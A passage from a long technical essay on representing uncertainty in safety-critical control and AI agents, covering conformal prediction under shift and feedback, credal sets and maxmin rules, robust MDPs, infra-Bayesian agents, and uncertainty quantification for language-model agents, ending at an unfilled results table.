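Reweighting needs more specific knowledge. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes weighting each calibration score by how much more likely its input is under the new conditions. If low sun rises from 5% of drives to 20%, each low-sun score gets a weight of 4 and the others get about 0.84. This works if the weights are right and the network's errors in low sun are the same as before. It can't help with conditions that never occurred in calibration, because there are no scores to weight. For gradual drift, engineers can give recent scores more weight, but *Not all distributional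 shifts are equal* (2024) notes that they must choose these weights independently of the data.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption of exchangeability altogether. Their method adjusts the working failure rate *a*ₜ after every case:

*a*ₜ₊₁ = *a*ₜ + *γ*(*a* − *m*ₜ)

where *m*ₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise. With *a* = 0.05 and *γ* = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0095, which widens the next bound, and a success raises it by 0.0005. Whatever process generates the data, after 10,000 cases the share of misses is within about one percentage point of 5%.

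A long-run average is a poor guarantee for a car. Suppose the method runs on single frames at ten a second. After 90 seconds of clear road without a miss, the working rate has risen to 0.5, so the bound is only the median of the stored errors. If the car then enters glare that causes errors larger than any stored one, it can have 53 misses in a row, lasting more than five seconds, before the bound becomes infinite. The long-run miss rate would still meet its target. The method also requires the car to learn the true gap soon after each estimate, and a car with an instrument accurate enough for that could use its readings to drive instead.

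### When the bound changes the controller

Building a conformal bound into a controller changes the conditions under which the bound was calibrated. An engineer calibrates on drives under the old controller, computes a margin and builds it into a new controller. The new controller drives differently, so the car encounters different scenes and makes different errors. Conformal methods can describe the errors of a fixed controller, but *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that using those bounds to choose a controller invalidates the guarantee.

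*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an error bound calibrated under one controller fails under a new one. A machine is safe while its distance *x* from an edge is positive. In the engineer's model, a positive command *u* moves the machine away from the edge at speed *u*, but in fact it moves the machine towards the edge at speed (1 + *x*)*u*. The old controller always sends −0.3, so the machine moves away from the edge and every calibration run is safe. The 90% bound on the model's error over two units of time is 1.34. To guard against errors of that size, the new controller sends commands of at least 0.84 everywhere between the starting positions and the edge, since positive commands are the safe ones according to the model. In every run, the machine now goes over the edge and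 the model's error exceeds the bound.

A careful engineer would have noticed a problem, because the model's errors during calibration were at least twice as large as the command. But the example proves that coverage can drop from 90% to zero even with unlimited calibration data.

One solution is to choose scores that the controller can't affect. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) did this in *Perceive With Confidence* for a four-legged robot that navigates between chairs. They treat each room as one case and score it by how far they must enlarge the network's boxes around the chairs to enclose every chair from every sampled viewpoint. The bound then holds wherever the controller takes the robot, provided the sampled viewpoints are dense enough.

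For a target of 85%, this meant adding 0.73 m to each side of a box. The robot could still get through because it treated a place as occupied only if every view so far had marked it as occupied. It stayed safe in 27 of 30 real rooms. Thirty rooms are too few to confirm the 85%, since 27 successes are compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%. When the team instead averaged the errors over viewpoints, the margin was only 0.02 m and the robot hit a chair in half of the trials, so averaging was clearly a mistake. The method works only for obstacles that stay still.

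Pedestrians and other drivers react to the car, so changing its controller can change how they move. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate after each change of controller and repeat until the margin settles. They prove that it settles if a change in the margin always causes a smaller change in the next one. Suppose each new margin is 1 m plus half of the old one. Starting from zero, the margins are 1, 1.5 and 1.75 m, and they approach 2 m. If each new margin were 1 m plus 1.2 times the old one, the margins would grow without limit. This is the small-gain condition again, applied to successive versions of the controller instead of successive moments in a drive. However, *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that convergence doesn't establish coverage after each update, so drives made before the margin settles have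 no guarantee.

The team behind the example of the edge has a method that does cover every update. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* for cases such as a car among pedestrians, and their 2026 paper applies it to errors in a model of the machine's own motion. The idea is to add an allowance for how much the errors could grow when the controller changes. If the present margin is *r*, the latest calibration gives *q*, and errors change by at most *κ* metres per metre of margin, the new margin *r*′ must satisfy

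*r*′ ≥ *q* + *κ*|*r*′ − *r*|

With *r* = 2 m, *q* = 1.4 m and *κ* = 0.2, the smallest such margin is 1.5 m. The engineer may therefore reduce the margin, but not to the 1.4 m estimated from the data.

The guarantee depends on *κ*, which the team derives from limits on how sharply the machine, the controller and the pedestrians can respond to small changes. A limit on how abruptly a pedestrian can react to a car seems hard to justify. The derived value of *κ* also grows exponentially with the length of the run, so it may be far too large to be useful for long drives. *κ* can be estimated from data instead, but the guarantee then holds with less confidence. Unlike the 2026 version, the 2025 version also requires a first margin that is already safe. Both papers report tests on only a few case studies.

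Prinster and colleagues limit the change in behaviour directly. Their method applies to controllers that choose actions at random with known probabilities, and it starts from one known to be safe. If a new controller is never more than three times as likely as the safe one to take any action in any situation, and the safe one breaks a rule 1% of the time, the new one breaks it at most 3% of the time. The method uses data from the safe controller to work out how high this ratio can go for a chosen risk. It needs no sharpness limit like *κ*, but the environment must respond to each action as it did before. That assumption is easier to accept in the settings where the team tested the method than in traffic. They tested it on the design of biological molecules and on active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to have labelled next.

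### A weaker assumption within probability theory

Conformal prediction still relies on probability theory. Its proof is a short probability calculation, and it assumes exchangeability, a property of the joint distribution that de Finetti also assumed for coin tosses. But engineers don't have to specify that distribution. This is an advantage over the Kalman filter, which assumes independent, normal noise, because engineers can often make drives roughly exchangeable by sampling them at random, but they can't make a network's errors normal. However, the method doesn't give the probability of an error of any particular size, and its guarantee applies to drives in general, not to any individual drive.

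In its basic form, conformal prediction is best seen as an extension of the bounded-error tradition. The controller still guards against every error within a bound, but the engineer can now state how often the bound will hold. The adaptive version by Gibbs and Candès departs further from standard theory, since it needs no distribution and replaces Bayes' rule with a simple correction after each miss. But its guarantee is too weak to ensure safety on its own. The closed-loop versions with stronger guarantees require extra knowledge, such as how fast errors can grow when the controller changes, which engineers cannot get from calibration runs under the old controller alone.

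## Sets of probabilities in place of a single distribution

An engineer who cannot justify a single probability distribution can use a credal set, which contains every distribution consistent with the evidence. If tests show that a detector misses between 1% and 3% of pedestrians, the set has one distribution for each rate in that range.

### Known odds and unknown odds

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also contains 100 black or red balls, but the player isn't told how many of each. The player picks an urn and a colour, draws a ball, and wins $100 if the colour is right. Many people don't care which colour they bet on but prefer urn A. No single distribution explains this, because someone who is indifferent between the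 colours in urn B must give each a probability of one half, and a bet on urn B should then be as good as a bet on urn A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains the difference between the urns by distinguishing the balance of evidence from its weight. The evidence about both urns is balanced, but there is hardly any about urn B. The statistician Peter Walley argued in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) that no amount of reasoning will yield a uniquely reasonable answer from so little information. Credal sets show the difference directly, because the set for urn A contains only the probability one half, while the set for urn B contains every probability from 0 to 1.

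The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. When new evidence arrives, the usual procedure is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. In one of Walley's models, a detector that has missed *k* of *n* objects will miss the next one with a probability between

*k*/(*n* + *s*) and (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*)

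where *s*, usually 1 or 2, controls how fast the interval narrows. With *s* = 2, the interval is 0 to 1 before any tests, 4.9% to 6.9% after 5 misses in 100, and 5.0% to 5.2% after 50 in 1,000.

Exact probabilities can also produce a credal set. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of obstacles. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle 0.01% of the time. If nobody knows how the misses are related, the probability that both miss it could be anything from 0 to 1%, and the upper limit is 100 times the figure for independent misses.

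Belief functions, a related tool that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, distribute a total mass of 1 over sets of outcomes. Suppose a network puts 0.5 on "pedestrian", 0.3 on "pedestrian or cyclist" and 0.2 on "pedestrian, cyclist or car". The belief in an event is the total mass on sets contained in it, so the belief in "pedestrian" is 0.5. Its upper probability is 1, because all the mass is on sets that include pedestrians. For "cyclist" the two figures are 0 and 0.5. Every belief function corresponds to a credal set, but the converse does not hold.

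### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can record the difference between the urns without a credal set, by giving a probability to each possible composition of urn B. If all 101 compositions are equally likely, the chance of black on the first draw is one half, as with urn A. But after the player draws one black ball and puts it back, the chance that the next ball is black is 67% for urn B and still 50% for urn A. A single distribution can therefore distinguish even odds from ignorance through the way it changes with new evidence.

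The first bet, however, is worth $50 on either urn, so this reply doesn't justify preferring urn A. A suspicion that urn B contains few black balls doesn't justify it either, because that would be a reason to bet on red, as *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang et al., 2022) explains for a similar case. The preference may be a mistake, or a habit of people who have learned to distrust strangers offering bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model of such a habit that needs only ordinary probabilities, and cites experiments in which the preference was rarer than usual.

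An engineer also has to choose the distribution over compositions, and spreading probability evenly gives different results depending on the quantity it is spread over. Suppose the engineer knows only that a detector fails between 1 and 10 times an hour. Spreading probability evenly over the rate gives a 50% chance of more than 5.5 failures an hour. Spreading it evenly over the average time between failures, from 6 to 60 minutes, gives a 9% chance. The set of all distributions on the range gives the same result for either quantity, but it shows only that the probability is between 0 and 1.

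Whether a second level of uncertainty is necessary depends on what kind of thing is unknown. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?*, Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026) point out that an ordinary distribution can represent ignorance of a single value, such as a machine's starting position. If the unknown is itself a distribution, as with a detector's miss rate, representing ignorance of it requires a distribution over distributions or a set of distributions. Sale and colleagues consider sets less informative than distributions over distributions but often easier to specify.

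Defenders of single distributions also appeal to coherence. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, loses 20 cents whatever happens. De Finetti showed that only prices that obey the rules of probability avoid such sure losses. But he assumed that a person would buy and sell each ticket at the same price. Walley's theory lets them buy at or below the lower probability and sell at or above the upper one, which also avoids sure losses. Other arguments rely on the assumption that people can rank any two options. The philosopher Seamus Bradley criticises both kinds of argument in a thesis on scientific uncertainty. His criticism seems right, because coherence rules out contradictory odds and someone can give an interval of probabilities without contradicting themselves.

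### Choosing by the worst case

A credal set doesn't determine what to do. Steele (2007), in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences*, argues that it can make Ellsberg's choices permissible but can't explain them without some further element. Gilboa and Schmeidler supply one, the maxmin rule. For each action, the decision-maker finds the lowest expected value over the set *C*, and then picks the action for which this is highest:

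max over actions *a* of min over *p* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*a*)]

where *u* is the value of the result. A bet on urn A is worth $50. A bet on urn B is worth nothing if *C* contains every composition, and $40 if it contains only those with 40 to 60 black balls.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from assumptions about preferences. In the standard theory, someone who prefers one option to another must still prefer it after mixing both with any third option. They require this only if the third option has the same value whatever happens, because other options can act as hedges. For example, a player who bets on urn B by tossing a fair coin, choosing black for heads and red for tails, has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, although either bet alone might have no chance of winning. They also assume that people never dislike such hedges. Together with some routine conditions, these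 assumptions hold exactly when a person chooses as if by the maxmin rule with some set *C*.

Gilboa and Schmeidler published the final version in 1989. The theorem derives *C* from a person's choices, so engineers can't tell from a large set alone whether it reflects little knowledge or great caution.

### Ranges in a sequence of decisions

Robust Markov decision processes apply the maxmin rule to sequences of actions. Suppose a task requires ten successful steps, and each step succeeds with a probability between 0.8 and 0.95. The probability of completing the task is then between about 0.11 (0.8¹⁰) and 0.60 (0.95¹⁰), a much wider range than for a single step.

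A computer finds the best policy by working backwards from the end:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of min over *p* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *p*(*s*′)*V*(*s*′)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the average total reward that the machine can guarantee from state *s*, *r* is the immediate reward, and *p* ranges over the allowed distributions of the next state *s*′. Badings and colleagues describe this as a game in which the machine chooses actions and an adversary, often called nature, chooses the probabilities.

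The calculation takes the worst case separately for every state and action, an assumption known as rectangularity. Suppose the ten steps are five return flights by a drone, and a headwind in one direction is a tailwind in the other. In the strongest wind, a leg succeeds with probability 0.8 against the wind and 0.95 with it. If that wind stays the same throughout, a return flight succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and all five succeed with probability 0.25. If the calculation takes the worst case for each leg separately, the drone faces a headwind both ways, and the probability that all five flights succeed falls to 0.11.

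Engineers often accept this extra caution because it makes the problem manageable. According to Badings and colleagues, computers can solve problems with simple goals in polynomial time if the sets are convex and rectangular. Without rectangularity, the problem can become intractable. Rectangularity also limits learning. A hundred successes are evidence that a step's success probability is high if that probability is fixed but unknown, but they guarantee nothing about the next step if the probability can take any value in the range each time.

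### Sets of nearby distributions

Distributionally robust control protects against a set of distributions for the noise or error. The economist Herbert Scarf used the idea in 1958 to decide how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

A distance sensor has errors that average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the controller needs a margin that the error exceeds at most 1% of the time. If the errors are normal, 1.2 m is enough. If the engineer trusts only the mean and standard deviation, the margin has to be 5.0 m, because under some distribution with those values, the error would exceed any smaller margin more than 1% of the time.

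Newer methods get a smaller set by starting from recorded errors. A common choice is the set of all distributions that can result from moving the recorded errors by a limited average amount, called the Wasserstein distance. Suppose that 5 of 100 recorded errors were 1.3 m, the rest were below 0.5 m, and an error of 1.5 m causes a collision. The recorded collision rate is zero. If the permitted average shift is 1 cm, the five large errors are each 20 cm larger in the worst distribution, and the collision rate is 5%.

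In 2018 Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn showed that many such problems reduce to convex optimisation, which computers can solve efficiently. Statistical theory can help to choose the permitted shift if the recordings come from the conditions of use, but it can't determine how far the errors will move in glare that nobody recorded.

### Networks that output sets

Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* that learned components should themselves produce credal sets or belief functions. They call these second-order measures because they represent uncertainty about which distribution is right. They think a network should start from ignorance and let data reduce it, whereas a Bayesian network starts from a prior that may bias it for a long time. They concede that Bayesian models with priors over priors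 can represent ignorance, so their case rests partly on the objection that these models require a great deal of computation.

Their experiments compared four networks of the new kind with four Bayesian or ensemble networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. The new networks were better at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and combined high accuracy with well-calibrated confidence. But the networks also differed in how they were trained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using sets of probabilities.

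*Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed that difference by representing the same model's predictions both as a distribution that weighted them equally and as a credal set bounded by the lowest and highest probability for each class. The study made this comparison for six types of model and 14 benchmarks, with three measures of uncertainty for each representation. Fabio Cuzzolin co-authored both this study and the 2025 paper.

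Neither representation was consistently better. In one test, the models had to separate familiar images, from CIFAR-10, from unfamiliar photographs of house numbers. The score is the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. Depending on the uncertainty measure, it ranged from 0.766 to 0.817 for distributions and from 0.780 to 0.830 for credal sets. The choice of measure therefore mattered more than the choice between a distribution and a set. When the models could decline to classify the images with the highest uncertainty, the best results for the two representations were almost identical.

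A credal set built from an ensemble also can't represent uncertainty that the ensemble doesn't capture. In Young's two-region world, every well-trained copy predicts 50%, so the set shrinks to that one number, as if the odds were known to be even, which is the confusion credal sets were supposed to prevent.

Belief functions are hard to scale because 100 classes have about 10³⁰ subsets. Shariatmadar (2024), in *Generalisation of Total Uncertainty in AI*, describes a network that adds only 200 larger sets to the 100 single classes, chosen by how much the classes overlap, so it needs 300 outputs. Many of these systems then convert their output back into one distribution to make a prediction. A controller that used only this distribution would gain nothing from the set when it makes a decision. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that most of their methods guarantee no particular error rate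 unless engineers combine them with conformal prediction.

### When every model may be wrong

A credal set protects against the distributions in it, but the true one may lie outside. The economist Lars Peter Hansen and his co-authors therefore distinguish three layers of uncertainty. Risk is chance within a model, ambiguity is not knowing which model in a set is right, and misspecification is the possibility that none of them is. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci propose choosing the action with the highest value of

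min over *p* of { E*ₚ*[*u*] + *λ* × min over *q* in *Q* of *R*(*p*‖*q*) }

*Q* is the set of models, and *p* can be any distribution, including one outside *Q*. The relative entropy *R* measures how far *p* is from a model *q*, so distributions farther from the models count less. The parameter *λ* represents how much the decision-maker trusts the models.

Suppose that stopping a car in fog carries a loss of 5 and a crash a loss of 100. One model gives a 1% chance of a crash if the car drives on, and another gives 2%. The expected losses from driving on are 1 and 2, so ambiguity about which model is right does not justify stopping. To allow for misspecification of a single model, we can use the penalised worst-case loss, *λ* log E[exp(loss/*λ*)]. With *λ* = 50, this is 3.1 for the first model, so doubt about that model alone does not justify stopping either. For the second model it is 6.0,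 so a car that allows for both ambiguity and misspecification should stop. With *λ* = 20, the loss is 18 for the first model, which would justify stopping even without the second. The decision therefore depends heavily on *λ*, which has no obvious value for a camera in fog.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020 for AI safety, addresses the same problem differently. Its hypotheses can describe part of the world, such as "the detector misses at most 5% of frames", and leave the rest unspecified. The true world only has to satisfy a hypothesis, so nobody needs a complete model of it.

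The theory also repairs a flaw in the maxmin rule. Another of Ellsberg's urns contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Suppose a player wins $1 if a drawn ball is yellow, and otherwise learns that it isn't yellow and bets on red or blue. Beforehand, the better plan is to bet on blue, which gives an overall probability of winning of 2/3 whatever the proportion. With a plan to bet on red, that probability could be as low as 1/3. But once the player learns that the ball isn't yellow and applies Bayes' rule to each distribution, the lowest probability is 0 for blue and 1/3 for red. The maxmin rule then favours red, so the player abandons the plan.

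*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains how the new theory prevents this. The theory replaces each distribution *μ* with a pair (*λμ*, *b*), under which a reward *f* is worth *λ*E[*f*] + *b*. Here *λ* is only a scale factor. After an observation, the offset *b* increases by the expected reward from the possibilities that were ruled out. With *y* yellow balls in the urn, *b* becomes *y*/90. Betting on blue is then worth (60 − *y*)/90 + *y*/90 = 2/3, while betting on red is worth (30 + *y*)/90, which could be as low as 1/3. The player therefore keeps to the plan. The drawback is that rewards that can no longer happen still influence the decision.

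### The bandit experiments

Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind and tested it on two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. In the first experiment, the first arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change at every step, even in response to the agent. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, it averages 0.3 less per step than the better arm would give, while an agent that always picks the first arm can average 0.5 less.

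This is weak evidence against Bayesian agents. Each Bayesian agent in the test was certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that one with an even prior would also pick the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't learn here, and it shouldn't, because past payments guarantee nothing about the next one.

In another experiment, the agent does learn. One arm pays with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a risky world, pulling the better arm also sometimes leads to a loss of 1,000. The results imply that the chance of this loss is about 1% per pull, over 100 pulls. The agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better, but none to whether the world is risky.

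| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 |

Regret is again relative to the best possible policy, and the Bayesian agents shown here always pick the arm that looks best. When risky worlds were common, the infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian agent with the right prior and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When risky worlds were rare, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. Its average regret was also higher, because even if the Bayesian agent lost the maximum of about 960 in every risky world, this would add only about 10 to the Bayesian agent's average.

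The better arm is worth 0.7 − 10*α* per pull, where *α* is the probability that the world is risky, so avoiding it makes sense only if *α* is above 4%. An agent whose credal set limits *α* to between 0 and 2% would choose the better arm even under the maxmin rule. The infra-Bayesian agent was too cautious because its designers chose a set that allowed every value of *α*, which the theory does not require.

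The paper also tests Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box according to how it expects the agent to choose. Traffic is similar in that other drivers may anticipate how a car will behave. The agent chose correctly at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew that accuracy and the payoffs, so the result doesn't test the use of sets of probabilities. So far the software handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change, so it can't be applied to driving.

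### Widening intervals and lost bets

Learning can widen a credal set, an effect called dilation. Suppose a fair coin has landed unseen, and *X* is an unrelated event we know nothing about. A sensor reports only whether "heads" and *X* have the same truth value. Before the report, the probability of heads is exactly one half. If the values match, heads is true exactly when *X* is, so its probability could be anything from 0 to 1. If they differ, heads is true exactly when *X* is false, so the range is again 0 to 1.

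A maxmin agent that updates each distribution would pay 40 cents for a $1 ticket on heads before the report, but nothing after either report. It might therefore pay money to keep the sensor switched off. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that losses of opinion like dilation occur under a broader class of theories, not only with credal sets. The wider interval is a reasonable description, since the report has tied the coin to something unknown. But a robot needs a rule that stops it from discarding a good plan. The infra-Bayesian update is such a rule, because an agent using it still buys the ticket after either report.

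Philosopher Adam Elga raises a related objection. One bet loses $10 if *H* is true and wins $15 if it is false, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain, but a maxmin agent that knows nothing about *H* and considers each bet alone refuses both. Elga concludes that rational people need exact probabilities. Chandler replies that at least one theory of imprecise probabilities satisfies a slightly weaker principle than the one Elga relies on, and that Elga gives no reason to demand the stronger one. An agent that knows both bets are coming can also evaluate them together and accept both. For a machine, this is a reason to consider the worst case for a whole task rather than for each action separately.

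Choosing the set is a harder problem. An engineer who can't justify a probability of 0.87 may find it no easier to justify limits of 0.8 and 0.95. Shariatmadar describes a compromise called contamination, which gives weight 1 − *ε* to a best-guess distribution and *ε* to the worst case. The engineer then has to justify the value of *ε*. In the trap experiment, an agent whose best guess was a 1% chance of a risky world would become cautious once *ε* passed about 3%.

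However, a decision often depends only on whether the probability is above or below a threshold. In the trap experiment, an engineer who can show that *α* is below 4% doesn't need to know whether it is 1% or 2%. Credal sets are most useful for this kind of check. If the same action is best under every distribution in a wide set, the missing precision doesn't matter. If the best action varies across the set, the engineer knows which quantity to measure.

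### How new are these theories?

Most of these theories are new frameworks compared with using a single distribution, judged by how they represent uncertainty, update it and use it in decisions. Most are also older than modern neural networks.

| Theory | Representation | Updating | Decision | Early work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal sets with maxmin | Set of distributions | Bayes' rule for each | Best worst-case average | 1961; axioms in the 1980s |
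| Belief functions | Mass on sets of outcomes | Dempster's rule for combining evidence | Several rules | 1960s |
| Robust Markov decision processes | Sets of transition probabilities | Revise the sets from data | Best worst-case average | 1973 |
| Distributionally robust control | Distributions near an estimate | Revise the estimate from data | Best worst-case average | 1958 |
| Penalised misspecification | Set of models and a level of trust | Not fixed by the criterion | Best penalised worst case | 1973, for one model |
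| Infra-Bayesianism | Set of scaled distributions with offsets | Bayes' rule with an offset | Best worst-case average | 2020 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* traces the underlying doubt to Keynes, who denied in 1921 that every probability has a numerical value. Gilboa and Schmeidler called their theory an extension of the Bayesian one, which is fair in the sense that it gives the ordinary Bayesian rule when the set has only one member. Epistemic AI has no row in the table because it applies credal sets and belief functions to neural networks without changing their theory. *probly* (2026), a paper on software for such networks, notes that measuring uncertainty in credal sets is a much older problem than measuring it in distributions over distributions.

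Infra-Bayesianism best qualifies as a recent theory because it changes the updating rule as well as the representation of uncertainty. But its motivation, that the world is too complex for any agent to model fully, applies equally to hand-written software.

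## Language-model agents: unclear tasks and long chains of steps

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, such as searching a database, running code or sending the user a message, then reads the result and chooses again. A car's perception network has a fixed task, such as estimating the gap ahead, but an agent gets its task in ordinary language, which may not make clear what the user wants. For example, "Cancel my booking" is ambiguous if the user has two. The agent may then take dozens of steps, each depending on the ones before.

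### When the task itself is unclear

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that language-model agents need a different treatment of uncertainty because requests are often underspecified. The task may be unclear, as when a user pastes in a contract without saying whether they want a summary or a list of risks. Context may also be missing, as when a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries had this kind of ambiguity. More training can't remove this uncertainty, since even a model that had memorized every release date would have to guess the country.

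Their main objection to the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic", besides the conflicting definitions, is that a follow-up question can remove uncertainty that otherwise looks irreducible. If the user hasn't said which country they mean, no model could do better than guess from the words so far, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the agent can ask which country, so the uncertainty also looks epistemic. Once the agent decides to stop asking, any remaining doubt is irreducible again. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had already made the same point about engineering models.

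The mathematics is less unusual than the argument suggests. Kirchhof and colleagues average over the possible tasks *t*, given the conversation *x*:

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*y* | *t*) P(*t* | *x*)

This is the ordinary rule for an unknown quantity. Suppose the user means one of two countries with equal probability, and the model has the right date for each. The total uncertainty about the answer is one bit, all of it missing information about *t*. This uncertainty is also mechanism-reducible in Young's sense, because asking the user would remove it. A probability distribution over tasks represents this situation well, although two labels are too few to describe it.

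Decision theory also covers whether an agent should ask the user a question. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) relates this choice to the value of information, which Ronald Howard formulated in 1966. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the user wants to cancel the later of two bookings. Cancelling the wrong one has a loss of 100, and asking has a loss of 2 for the time and annoyance. Guessing has an expected loss of 20, so the agent should ask. It should guess only if the probability of guessing correctly is above 98%.

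This calculation assumes that the user has a definite task in mind, but some users don't. Someone who asks for "a nice hotel" may decide between the beach and the old town only after seeing what the agent suggests, and the order of the suggestions may affect the decision. One could still assign a probability to each final choice for each way the agent could ask. But it is unclear how to score the agent's success, because its own actions help determine the goal. Kirchhof and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the question stays the same throughout the conversation.

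They also present arguments against their own position. One is that the two old categories of uncertainty remain useful during training, particularly for choosing which examples to label next. Another is that an agent might learn when to ask questions from records of past conversations, without any theory of interaction. They accept this for standardised exchanges, such as a customer-service agent filling in a form, but warn that an agent copying old conversations may ask for details the user has already given. They also think a number is the better way to express uncertainty to another program, although a description of the competing possibilities may serve a person better.

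After these concessions, their position is mainly a proposal for research on how agents should interact with users, and it does not require changing probability theory. Their evidence on current ability is also dated. In the test they cite, the best model, a version of GPT-3.5, detected ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

### An agent's run as a random process

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026; first posted in February 2026 under another title) argues more explicitly that "a new principled framework for agent UQ [uncertainty quantification] is needed". It objects that most existing methods score a single answer to a single question, whereas an agent keeps receiving new information.

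They describe a run as a sequence of turns. In turn *i* the agent takes an action *A*ᵢ, which depends on the stored state *E*ᵢ₋₁ and the latest observation *O*ᵢ₋₁. The state consists of the conversation log and the contents of the system's database, and a fixed rule updates it after each action. A new observation *O*ᵢ then arrives from the user or a tool. The probability of the whole run is

P(run) = P(*E*₀, *O*₀) × Π P(*A*ᵢ | *E*ᵢ₋₁, *O*ᵢ₋₁) × P(*O*ᵢ | *A*ᵢ, *E*ᵢ)

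where *E*₀ is the task specification, *O*₀ is the user's first message, and the product runs over all the turns. If an agent asks for a booking number with probability 0.9, and the user then supplies it with probability 0.8, that turn contributes 0.72.

Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the entropies add up. This is the chain rule:

*U*(run) = *U*(*E*₀, *O*₀) + Σ [*U*(*A*ᵢ | *E*ᵢ₋₁, *O*ᵢ₋₁) + *U*(*O*ᵢ | *A*ᵢ, *E*ᵢ)]

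Suppose the opening is certain, the agent is equally likely to take either of two actions, and the user then gives one of four equally likely replies. The action contributes one bit and the reply two. The total is three bits, which is the entropy of eight equally likely runs.

This formulation is useful because it separates the agent's own uncertainty from uncertainty about users and tools. But it uses a single probability distribution and the standard rules of probability, so it extends the probabilistic tradition. It closely resembles a partially observable Markov decision process, a 1960s model of an agent that can't see the full state of its surroundings. Oh and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and list some differences. The possible actions and observations are practically endless because they consist of language, the agent has no explicit distribution over the hidden state, and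 the uncertainty of interest is mostly the agent's own. These differences make the calculations harder, but they don't show that probability is the wrong tool.

Oh and colleagues say their formulation may not cover cases in which users or tools supply unreliable or deliberately false information. These cases are the strongest reason for a new framework, but they leave them for later work. They suggest other formalisms for such cases, including Walley's imprecise probabilities, which are decades old.

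The total uncertainty given by the chain rule is also a poor guide to whether a run will fail. If an agent has to read three files and any order will do, the choice of order adds 2.6 bits of harmless uncertainty. Asking the user a clarifying question adds uncertainty about the reply, but makes success more likely.

Oh and colleagues sketch a remedy for the second problem. When the agent consults a user or a tool, and its action fits the known facts, they reduce the uncertainty score by the information that the result provides about the original request. Otherwise they add the turn's uncertainty as before. This is a reasonable idea for a score, but it depends on a crude classification of actions. Thinking without consulting a user or a tool counts as non-interactive, so an agent that finds its own arithmetic mistake this way would get a higher uncertainty score.

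### Predicting failure in customer service

Oh and colleagues tested three existing measures on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Its retail tasks include cancelling orders and returning goods, and its telecom tasks involve fixing a phone's service, mobile data or picture messaging. The agent was either GPT-4.1 or Kimi-K2.5, and a separate copy of Kimi-K2.5 played the customer. Each agent attempted 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks once each.

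Two of the measures used the probabilities the model gave to pieces of text as it wrote. One was how improbable the chosen text was, on average, and the other was the average entropy over the model's leading options. For the third, the model stated its confidence at every turn. The scores below are AUROC values, on which random guessing scores 0.5. For the first two measures, AUROC is the chance that a failed run looks more uncertain than a successful one. For stated confidence, it is the chance that a successful run has the higher confidence.

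| Agent and domain | Tasks completed | Surprise | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
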